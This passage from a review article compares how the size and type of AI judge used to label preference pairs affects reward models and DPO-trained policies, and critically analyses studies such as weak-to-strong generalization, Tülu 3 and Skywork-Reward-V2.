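or 4.5 percentage points. Most of the 39.4% disagreement is therefore a tie between two imperfect labelers. The human labels still come out ahead, which makes it odd that the policy trained on them usually scored lower. Either the lead is chance, as the repeated splits suggest, or the judge's errors are easier on the policy than the crowdworkers' errors.

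Some disagreements between the judge and the crowdworkers look like human mistakes. When a user asked which vegetables are healthiest, one answer suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the other only asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. The crowdworker preferred the question, but the judge preferred the list of vegetables, as did the gold model, which scored the list 6.82 and the question 3.25. Another of the paper's examples is less reassuring. The judge and the gold model both preferred an answer saying that heavier people may tolerate alcohol less well, when they usually tolerate it better. The crowdworker chose an answer claiming that the body stores alcohol as fat. Both answers were bad, but the gold model gave the more cautious-sounding one 8.05.

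To check that the disputed pairs were close, the researchers took 100 pairs on which the judge and people agreed and 100 on which they disagreed. They asked GPT-4 ten times which answer in each pair was better and recorded the share of verdicts on the majority side. The share averaged 0.84 for the agreed pairs and 0.66 for the disputed ones. The researchers describe this measure as running from 0.5 to 1, but ten tosses of a fair coin would average 0.62, so GPT-4's verdicts on the disputed pairs were only slightly more consistent than chance. Labels on such pairs would teach a policy little, whatever the size of the judge.

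### What fine-tuning supplies without the preferences

The study's most surprising result is the gain of 1.79 from labels that all contradict people. SFT on the winning answers, which every policy went through first, is a simpler explanation for this gain than the contradictions being useful. Fine-tuning a raw OPT model on any reasonable dialogue answers teaches it to respond like an assistant, whichever answer in each pair is used.

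The paper gives no score for a policy with SFT alone, but two rows of the table come close to supplying one. The judge's contradictions gave the policy winning answers that averaged 5.17. In the random control, 60.6% of the winners are the crowdworkers' choices and the rest are their rejects, so the winners average

$$0.606 \times 5.77 + 0.394 \times 4.23 \approx 5.16$$

The SFT text was therefore of the same quality in both cases, and the DPO preferences carried almost no information in either. The winners were on average 0.36 worse than the losers in the first case and about 0.32 better in the second. The two policies gained 1.79 and 1.69. If DPO did little in both cases, SFT alone may account for around 1.7 points, or two-thirds of the 2.61 the full method achieved.

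Another experiment gives a lower estimate of SFT's contribution. DPO on the judge's labels gained 1.61 points without SFT and 2.61 with it, a difference of one point. The two estimates differ because SFT and DPO partly teach the same things. On both estimates, the part of the gain that depends on preference quality is smaller than the headline figure, perhaps 0.9 to 1.6 points.

The random control also shows that preferences can do a lot of harm. The policy trained only on reversed human labels ended 0.69 below the untouched model, even though it had also gone through SFT on the crowdworkers' rejected responses. DPO must have more than undone the benefit of SFT. OPT-125M's labels are thus much better than their 60.6% agreement suggests, and the control is the study's best evidence for this.

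### Who judges the judges

All of the scores so far depend on the gold reward model. For dialogue, this was a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on a public dataset called Unified-Feedback. Tao and Li took the model from a leaderboard of reward models and don't describe whose preferences the dataset records. Those preferences affect how to read the comparison with GPT-4. If the dataset includes HH-RLHF, the gold model has learned the preferences of the same crowdworkers as the three trained judges, and it would give lower scores to a policy that follows GPT-4's different preferences. If much of the data came from GPT-4 or similar models, the bias would favor GPT-4, and its last place would be more surprising.

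Two other gold models rank policies trained on human labels and those trained on OPT-125M labels in the same order as the first gold model in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is at the smallest policy size, where the scores are 0.31 and 0.30. Both models come from the same leaderboard as the first, so they may share training data with it. The researchers rescored only these policies, so GPT-4's position depends on one gold model.

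GPT-4 provided a more independent check. For each of five policy models, it compared answers to 100 test prompts from a policy trained on human labels and one trained on OPT-125M's labels. The policies trained on OPT-125M's labels won close to half of the comparisons each time. This supports the claim that the two kinds of label are about equally good, but not the stronger claim that the small judge's labels are better. With only 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a result near 50% is compatible with a true win rate of 42% or 58%.

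No people rated the finished policies. The judge also labelled pairs drawn at random from the dataset it had trained on, which is the easiest case. A developer would more often train a judge on old human labels and then use it on new prompts and a new model's answers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a 2026 study of reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, examines this problem and calls it preference shift.

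### Why OpenAI found a large loss from weak labels

The year before, researchers at OpenAI had run a similar experiment and got a much more discouraging result. To study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small models supervise large ones. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute.

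One of OpenAI's three tasks was reward modelling on the comparisons it used to train ChatGPT. The researchers trained a weak model on half of the human comparisons, had it label the other half with probabilities, and trained a stronger reward model on those labels. As a ceiling, they trained a third reward model, the same size as the strong one, on human labels. These steps resemble the first two steps of Tao and Li's method, but OpenAI measured the strong reward model's accuracy and did not go on to train a policy.

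Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR),

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{a_{\mathrm{student}} - a_{\mathrm{weak}}}{a_{\mathrm{ceiling}} - a_{\mathrm{weak}}}$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy on human labels and the student is the strong model trained on weak labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling 70% and the student 61%, the PGR is 10%. A student that does as well as one trained on human labels has a PGR of 100%.

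On ordinary language tasks, such as answering science questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the ChatGPT comparisons, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size. Measured the same way, but with gold reward instead of accuracy, training on OPT-125M's labels recovered slightly more than the whole gap.

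Burns and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result. The first is that the student learns to copy its weak supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy on human labels often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment, which requires human labels to find, raised the PGR by about 5 points. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. But larger students copied fewer of the errors, so copying can't fully explain the poor result.

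The second explanation is that the strong model did not already have a notion of what makes one chat answer better than another, or none that a few weak labels could bring out. To test this, the researchers first fine-tuned the strong model to predict all the answers in the comparison data, good and bad, without telling it which ones people preferred. The PGR rose by 10 to 20 points, and it reached 30 to 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment. They had also adjusted the ceiling for the extra fine-tuning, so the improvement was in how well the weak labels carried over.

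Tao and Li dispute the relevance of these figures on two grounds. They argue that OpenAI tested only scoring and classification, whereas alignment is about the text a model writes. They also argue that accuracy on human labels is a questionable measure of success because human preferences are noisy.

The first objection is sound. Google's experiment with PaLM 2 XS had already shown that a gap in reward-model accuracy can almost disappear in the policy, and Burns and colleagues say they did not study the reinforcement-learning step. The second objection is weaker. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ appears to have accuracy $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$. In the formula for PGR, the added $\varepsilon$ cancels in each difference and the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)$ cancels in the division, so random noise in the test labels makes the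 PGR harder to measure but doesn't lower it. Only a consistent flaw in the human labels could lower it, such as a preference for long answers, which the ceiling model would learn and then get credit for.

The data and the training steps probably account for more of the disagreement. HH-RLHF labels are so noisy that a judge doesn't have to be very good to match a policy trained on them. OpenAI's comparisons are private, so outsiders can't tell how clean they are. The policies in the later study also went through SFT on dialogue answers before preference training, much like the extra fine-tuning that helped OpenAI's students. SFT produced a large part of their gain regardless of the labeler.

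Tao and Li also checked whether their policy had just copied its judge. For each test prompt, they measured how similar each model's answer was to the one crowdworkers preferred, then compared these scores between models. The scores of the policy trained on OPT-125M's labels correlated more strongly with those of the policy trained on human labels ($R^2 = 0.58$) than with OPT-125M's ($R^2 = 0.49$). However, the two policies are the same size and started from the same model, so they would probably resemble each other whatever labels they were trained on.

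Neither study tests the case where their results would conflict, in which a developer trains a large reward model on a tiny judge's labels and then optimizes a policy against it hard enough to expose the reward model's inherited errors. Burns and colleagues list as an open problem whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable under reinforcement learning. One pass of DPO on a policy with 1.3 billion parameters does not test this.

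## Small judges trained on human preferences, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters

OPT-125M agreed with crowdworkers on only about 60% of pairs, yet policies trained on its labels did about as well as policies trained on human ones. Larger judges trained on the same kind of labels should agree with people more often, and Afzali and colleagues measured by how much, using Tao and Li's setup.

### Agreement by size for Qwen2.5 judges

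The judges were four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The researchers turned each one into an ordinary reward model and trained it on human labels for 30% of a dataset, which came to between 10,000 and 11,000 pairs each for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Size of judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit TL;DR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 63.5% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
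| 1.5 billion | 65.9% | 64.7% | 61.0% | 63.9% |
| 3 billion | 66.6% | 65.3% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| 7 billion | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

A fourteenfold increase in parameters raised average agreement by 3.2 points, or just under one point per doubling. The gain was 4.0 points for helpfulness, 3.6 for harmlessness and 2.2 for summaries. Two-thirds of the harmlessness gain came between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but almost half of the helpfulness gain came between 3 and 7 billion, so returns do not clearly diminish over this range. Afzali and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not very sensitive to size, probably because picking the better of two answers is fairly simple, and that a small judge is the efficient choice.

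The differences are small enough for chance to obscure them. The paper gives the 0.5-billion-parameter judge two different harmlessness scores, 63.5% and 65.3%, and the gap between them is half as large as the whole gain from size. OPT-125M, which is a quarter of the size of the smallest Qwen judge and two years older, scores 67.2% on harmlessness in one table and 69.1% in another, at least as high as the largest Qwen judge. On helpfulness, it scores between the smallest and largest Qwen judges.

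Noise in the human labels also flattens the curve. If a quarter of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong at random, the formula given earlier for noisy test labels implies that a perfect judge would agree with them 75% of the time, and every difference in true accuracy would appear half as large. The harmlessness scores of 63.5% and 67.1% would then correspond to true accuracies of 77% and 84%. The one-quarter figure is only an assumption, but the noise in HH-RLHF is probably large.

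The summarization scores are harder to explain this way. People agree with one another on 73–77% of those comparisons, and Google's reward models, built on its smallest PaLM 2, reached 74% accuracy, so a 7-billion-parameter judge at 62.9% is well below what a small model can do on this task. The cause is difficult to trace because the paper gives the number of posts and summaries in its version of the dataset, but not the number of human comparisons.

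### The number of labels and the training method

The judge's training affected agreement at least as much as its size did. OPT-125M averaged 62.3% on harmlessness and helpfulness when trained on 10% of the human labels and 66.3% when trained on 30%, with no further gain at 50%. Tripling the labels added 4.0 points, while the fourteenfold increase in the size of the Qwen judges added 3.8 on the same two tasks. A developer with only a few thousand labels would probably gain more from collecting more labels than from using a larger judge.

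The training method made a larger difference. Afzali and colleagues compared their reward-model judges with judges trained by SFT and DPO, the method Tao and Li used. Averaged over two small models and three sets of labels, the reward models agreed with people 64.8% of the time and the DPO judges 54.9%. The reward models also took half as long to train.

Part of that ten-point gap may come from how the researchers read the DPO judges' preferences. They seem to have compared the two answers' probabilities directly. A long text has a lower probability than a short one almost regardless of quality, so this method would bias the judges towards short answers.

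### Policies trained on the small judge's plain labels

Afzali and colleagues then tested how training on the labels affected a policy. They measured gold reward accuracy, the share of test prompts on which a gold reward model scores the policy's answer above the SFT model's answer. A score of 50% means preference training produced no improvement on this measure.

Their baseline follows Tao and Li. It uses OPT-125M as the judge for OPT policies and Qwen2.5-0.5B for Qwen policies, and it weights every label equally. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy on human labels for the same 70% of the pairs and another on human labels for the whole dataset.

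| Policy and task | Small judge's labels | Human labels, same pairs | Human labels, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, dialogue | 66.7% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, Reddit TL;DR | 44.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dialogue | 72.0% | 71.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Reddit TL;DR | 60.1% | 61.2% | 63.4% |

Training on the full set of human labels gave better results in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 9.5 points. In the worst case, training on the small judge's labels left the policy worse than SFT alone.

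On the same pairs, human labels and the small judge's labels gave much closer results. Across eight policy sizes and two tasks, the small judge's labels gave the better policy in 8 of the 16 combinations. Their losses were concentrated among the OPT policies on summaries, where human labels did better at every size, by 5.2 points on average. With the Qwen judge and policies, the small judge's labels did better in three of the four summarization comparisons. When GPT-4 instead compared answers from the largest policies, trained with three methods, the averages again split evenly between the two kinds of label.

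These results partly support the claim that small judges rival people. At least on dialogue, a small judge's labels train a policy about as well as human labels for the same pairs, but not as well as the full set of human labels. The judge must also first be trained on 30% of that full set. The paper's stronger claim, that a fraction of the human labels can beat all of them, depends on weighting each pair by the judge's confidence. This method beat the full human set in seven of eight comparisons.

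Even the limited claim rests on noisy measurements. The researchers ran each configuration once. For what appears to be the same setup, the OPT-1.3B policy trained on human dialogue labels scores 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another, and the Qwen2.5-7B policy scores 71.1% and 61.8%. Those gaps are larger than most of the differences between training on human and AI labels. In the second set of tables, training on the small judge's labels beat training on human ones in five of six comparisons, but usually by less than two points.

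It is also odd that judges which reportedly agree with people only 52–57% of the time do as well as people. One possible explanation comes from Tao and Li's experiment, where the judge disagreed with people mostly about pairs in which neither answer was much better. Another is that this evaluation is barely affected by the quality of the labels.

The mix of human labels used to train the judge affected the policy. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on different mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness data and had each version label the same balanced set of pairs. When the share of harmlessness data fell from 50% to 20%, the policy trained on the plain labels dropped from 57.1% to 52.2% on harmlessness and rose from 58.9% to 62.4% on helpfulness. They did not train policies on labels from their 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges, so the study does not show whether the larger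 judges' extra points of agreement would have affected the policy as much.

### Seven reward models trained on 26 million pairs

Scores rise more steeply with judge size when the training set is much larger. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million preference pairs and tested them on seven benchmarks. Among these, PPE Preference tests agreement with real human choices, and RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style.

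| Base model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | PPE Preference | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 65.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 | 66.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 77.3 | 86.5 |

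Among the Qwen3 models, the average rose by about 2.2 points per doubling in size, with smaller gains at larger sizes. On human choices alone, the rise was about 1.4 points per doubling, closer to the 0.8 that Afzali and colleagues found. The Llama models gained 13.5 points, 8.7 of them from 3 to 8 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the Llama model led the Qwen3 model by 6.5 points, most of what Qwen3 gained over its whole range. The choice of base model can matter as much as a large change in size.

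The larger models did better mainly on hard pairs, which the average doesn't show. On RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the better answer also has the better style, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 90.3 and the largest 91.9. On the hard pairs, the smallest scored 54.8, barely above guessing, and the largest 70.1. Errors on hard pairs are systematic, so they may harm a policy more than a few points of agreement suggest.

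Liu and colleagues nevertheless credit most of their success to the data, which came from more than 40 public collections. Human annotators checked a small part of the pairs with the help of search engines and other models. Language models then judged many of the rest, prompted with similar human-checked pairs as examples. In a test on one round of this process, filtering by prompted models without human examples raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. In a separate test, full human checking raised it by 3.2 points, more than the difference between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2, beating the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8.

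So these judges are not trained purely on human preferences, and the benchmarks measure how well a reward model ranks answers, not how good a policy it trains. Malik and colleagues note that better methods for evaluating reward models have not brought matching gains when developers use the models in training. The two studies are also connected, because Afzali and colleagues used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as their gold standard for dialogue. If the 40 collections include HH-RLHF, that gold model was trained on labels from the same crowdworkers the experiment compares with the small judge.

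The prompted models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, averaged 70.4 and 70.8 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, the prompted reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest setting, compared with 80.0 for the best of the seven trained models, with its lead coming from reasoning and coding questions.

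### A trained 8-billion-parameter judge against frontier models

More recently, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small trained judge with prompted models of the GPT-5.4 generation. The study asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. The researchers inserted the same advertisement at four points in the answer in each of 258 conversations, and annotators compared the versions two at a time. The annotators answered six questions, including which version read more naturally, which advertisement was more visible and which version they preferred overall. They did this once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark. For each question they could choose version A, version B or a tie, so uniform guessing would be right a third of the time.

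The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 80% of the conversations, using the annotator's verdict as the preferred answer and the other possible verdicts as rejected answers. They then tested it on the remaining conversations against eight prompted models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judge | Accuracy, marked as sponsored | Accuracy, not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 40.25% | 36.52% |
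| Best prompted frontier model | 48.14% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.32% (GPT-5.4) |
| Majority vote of the eight frontier models | 47.87% | 50.43% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 50.54% | 55.76% |

Before training, the small model did worse than all eight frontier models. After training, it beat the best of them by 2.40 points with the mark and 5.44 points without it. Both leads were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pooling the frontier models did not help, which suggests they share some of their errors.

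Ties explain much of the larger lead. On the unmarked advertisements, the trained judge identified 52.5% of the ties people had chosen, while GPT-5.4 identified 3.3%. When people preferred one ad, GPT-5.4 was slightly better, identifying 55.0% of the choices for A and 65.1% of those for B, compared with 49.6% and 63.3% for the trained judge. The small judge therefore partly learned how readily these annotators call a tie. That helps predict their answers, but training a policy on preference labels normally requires a winner in each pair.

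On the question about overall preference, which is the closest to an ordinary preference label, the small trained judge was competitive with prompted frontier models. It scored 59.1% on the unmarked advertisements, ahead of the best prompted model at 55.3%, and 53.6% on the marked ones, behind GPT-5.4 at 55.1%.

The task is also unusually well suited to training. The two versions contain the same answer and differ only in the position and wording of one advertisement, so a judge needs little general knowledge to compare them, but it has to predict what these readers find intrusive. Ai and colleagues found that the frontier models' preferences differed systematically from people's, with nearly all of the models favoring placing the advertisement at the end of the answer whether or not it was marked. Training on human choices can correct such a difference, but it is less likely to help a small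 model recognize a mistake in a proof.

### Why the prompted slope looks steeper

Among prompted PaLM 2 judges, agreement with people rose by 15.3 points from the smallest size to the largest, compared with 3.2 points for the trained Qwen2.5 judges. Some of this difference probably comes from training, which gives every size the same examples of what annotators prefer. A reward model also scores each answer separately, so it cannot have the position bias that probably lowered the smallest PaLM 2 model's agreement.

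Part of the contrast also comes from how the researchers measured agreement. Google left out the doubtful pairs, whereas Afzali and colleagues kept them, and noise on such pairs shrinks the differences between judges. Google's largest model may also be far more than 14 times the size of its smallest. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* averages combine benchmarks with different formats, some with more than two answers to choose from, so a one-point difference there is not equivalent to a one-point difference in agreement on dialogue pairs. Trained judges are also tested on pairs labelled by the same pool of people who labelled their training pairs, so learning those people's habits raises their scores. Size may matter more for trained judges when their labels contain no human noise, as in the short-story experiments by Raychev and colleagues, whose judges learned from a gold model.

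*LLMAdBench* avoids several of these problems because it tested prompted and trained judges on the same questions. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B trailed the best frontier model by 7.9 points on marked advertisements and 13.8 on unmarked ones. Fine-tuning more than closed both gaps. But Ai and colleagues fine-tuned only one size of model and none of the frontier models, so their result does not show how much a larger judge would gain from the same human labels.

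## GPT-4-class judges compared with cheaper judges and with no judge

Fine-tuning a judge requires human labels for the task, which many developers don't have. They instead prompt a strong general model, usually paying per request. In the experiments that tested such a model against a cheaper one or no judge, the results depended more on the answers being compared than on the judge.

### Five judges on the same answers

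*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) turns pretrained Llama 3.1 models into assistants. Ai2 adapted its labelling procedure from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Cui and colleagues released in 2023. For each prompt, four models each write an answer. The models are drawn at random from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes and families. The judge rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and a program averages the four ratings. The answer with the highest average becomes the winner, and one drawn at random from the lower-rated answers becomes the loser.

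To choose a judge for this procedure, the researchers had five models label the answers to 10,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. They trained one policy with DPO on each set of labels and tested the policies on twelve benchmarks. The table shows the average score over all twelve and the scores on the five that changed most.

| Judge | Average | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | DROP | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
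|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 86.2 | 80.8 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 86.6 | 79.4 | 62.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 86.6 | 79.8 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 85.3 | 81.4 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

HumanEval and its stricter version HumanEval+ test programming, DROP tests reading comprehension, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. AlpacaEval 2 measures the share of chat prompts on which a strong model prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. On each of the other seven benchmarks, which include tests of mathematics, general knowledge and safety, the five policies scored within 1.2 points of each other.

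The best and worst averages differ by only 0.7 points, and those for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differ by 0.4. Ai2 trained one policy per judge, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much the average would change in a repeat run. The individual benchmarks are noisy enough to produce gaps of this size. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2 points if their errors are independent. The widest gap in the table, 2.9 points between the two Llama judges, is about 1.5 standard errors. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its 1.7-point spread is a difference of about three problems.

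Small changes to the training data also moved the average by similar amounts in the team's other experiments. For example, adding one set of instruction-following prompts to the best mixture lowered its average from 62.27 to 61.99, though it raised the score on the skill the prompts targeted.

Judge size may still have a small real effect. In both families, the larger judge led to the better policy on nine of the twelve benchmarks. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini comes largely from DROP, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama's lead over the 70-billion-parameter one comes largely from AlpacaEval 2. One lucky training run can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, so nine out of twelve is weaker evidence than it would be if the benchmarks were independent. No judge was best on every benchmark. The policy trained with the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the lowest average score but the highest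 on HumanEval+.

Lambert and colleagues describe the judges as similar, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. They chose GPT-4o for their full dataset because it was easy to use, cheaper per request and fast through OpenAI's batch service.

The experiment covers a narrow range of judges, because even the smallest open one had 70 billion parameters. The UltraFeedback procedure probably narrows the differences between judges further, because it pairs the best of four answers with a random worse one. The four answers come from models of very different ability, so many of the pairs should be easy for any competent judge. The table also omits the model's score before preference training, so it does not show what share of the total gain the 0.7 points represent.

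Other choices in the same project mattered more. Training on Ai2's final mixture of preference data scored 1.8 points higher than training on UltraFeedback for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 3.3 points higher for the 70-billion one. Adding more prompts also helped, but adding more pairs from the same prompts did not. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and when Ai2 used every possible pair of answers to each prompt, 383,000 pairs in all, the average score stayed about the same.

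### A judge stronger than the model that wrote the examples

In open projects, another model often writes the example answers for SFT. Around 2023, the popular example sets contained mostly GPT-3.5 answers, while GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that this mismatch explains virtually all of the improvement other researchers had credited to GPT-4's feedback. They call the model that writes the examples the "teacher" and the judge the "critic".

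Their experiments use about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The original answers came from GPT-3.5. They had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts, and prepared several pretrained models, from Llama 7B to larger ones such as Mixtral, in two ways.

In the first, the model learned from example answers to all the prompts. In the second, it learned from example answers to 10% of the prompts and from preference labels on the other 90%. For each of those prompts, the researchers paired an answer from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned model, asked the critic which was better, and trained the model with DPO. They used only 10% of the prompts for SFT because more examples had added little in a test with Llama 7B. They paired the teacher's answer with the model's because this worked better than pairing two of the model's own answers.

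The researchers scored the finished models on the original AlpacaEval. Each model's score was the share of 805 prompts on which an evaluator preferred its answer to an older OpenAI model's. The evaluator was the same model as the critic and used the same prompt, which should have favoured preference training.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers and GPT-4 labeled the preferences, preference training raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT alone for every pretrained model except Llama 7B. But SFT on GPT-4's answers, with no preference labels, did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and labeled the preferences, preference training added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

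Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers wins 50% of comparisons. Training on preference labels raises this to 62% if GPT-4 is the judge and 56% if a smaller model is, so the larger judge seems to add six points. If the developer had started with GPT-4's answers, the model might have won 62% before any preference training, and neither judge would have added much. The measured effect of judge size would then be about zero, even with the same two judges. A study that does not say who wrote the SFT answers is therefore hard to interpret. Google's policies had started from Reddit users' summaries, which left plenty of room for a judge of any size to improve the policies.

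The choice of evaluator can also distort the comparison. To give preference training its best chance, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 both to label preferences and to evaluate the trained models. In a comparison of GPT-4 with smaller judges, the same setup would favour the model that had learned GPT-4's preferences.

How much a model gained also depended on the model itself. The researchers swapped the preference data of two same-size models, so each learned from pairs containing the other's answers.

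| Model being trained | Win rate, pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Win rate, pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the 2.6-point effect of the data could be chance, but the 23.5-point difference between the models is too large to be.

To explain why copying a strong teacher can work better than learning from its preferences, Sharma and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on half a million of the teacher's answers produced a better student than training on half a million labelled pairs of the student's own answers, because those pairs hardly ever contained an excellent answer for a judge to pick. This is a valid concern for weak policies, but it doesn't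 fully explain the main experiments, where every pair contained an answer from the teacher and preference training still added almost nothing when the teacher was GPT-4.

The study compared only GPT-4 and Claude as critics. It did not test judge size, but it shows how a comparison of judge sizes can go wrong. Its claim that feedback adds almost nothing after training on a strong teacher's examples also looks too broad, given later work. Ai2 fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on strong examples, some from people and some from GPT-4o. Preference training on GPT-4o's labels then raised the model's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. Those labels covered 271,000 prompts, several times as many as Sharma and colleagues used, and the benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and knowledge as well as chat. Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback. People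 often find it easier to recognize a detailed answer than to write one, so human labels can teach a policy things that human-written examples do not.

### Labelling pairs by the size of the model that wrote them

If GPT-4 writes one answer in a pair and a much weaker model writes the other, the label is fairly predictable without a judge. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a preference dataset in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They had two small models from the same family answer each prompt and always marked the larger model's answer as the winner. They hypothesize that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even when neither is better than what it already writes.

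An experiment with section headings shows why this is possible. Llama 3.2 3B originally used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO training on pairs in which the winner had three headings and the loser two, it used 81, making nearly every word a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers alone instead reduced the average from 5.9 to 4.4, because SFT teaches a model to imitate. DPO on the reversed pairs reduced it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged. DPO on the original pairs had pushed the model toward more headings, far beyond the number in any training answer. This effect is useful when the winners differ from the losers in ways that make answers better, but DPO will also amplify any other consistent difference between them.

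Quality followed the same pattern, though the gains were much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Llama 3.1 8B started with an average score of 63.9. SFT on the remaining winning answers lowered it to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter one, which raised the score to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2.

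For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues used Ai2's SFT model with 8 billion parameters and the 271,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. Ai2 had used answers from models as large as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o's ratings. Geng and colleagues used no model with more than 3 billion parameters to write or label the answers.

| Preference data | Source of labels | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | TruthfulQA |
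|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | – | 57.2 | 31.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | Model size | 59.3 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | Model size | 61.1 | 40.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | Model size | 63.4 | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| The same Qwen 2.5 answers | GPT-4o | 62.9 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, mostly larger models' answers | GPT-4o | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.1 |

The best of the judge-free datasets matched the Tülu 3 data, but the two differ in their answers as well as their labels. The fifth row is a better test of the judge because GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs of answers. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. The average score was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size rule's, a difference that is probably too small to matter. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions,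 and worse on mathematics. Geng and colleagues found the two policies comparable except on AlpacaEval 2, where the published averages imply that the policy trained by the size rule was several points ahead.

To find out which preference pairs are useful, the researchers combined seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible pairings and trained a policy on the data from each. They measured the average quality gap in each pairing by having GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend and its gap was already past that point, so a judge that widened it further would presumably have helped little.

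Once the winning answers were about as good as the policy's, better ones also added little. DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as winners improved the policy more than SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers did. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite, but the policy here had already been through SFT with strong examples, so it may have had less to learn from further examples.

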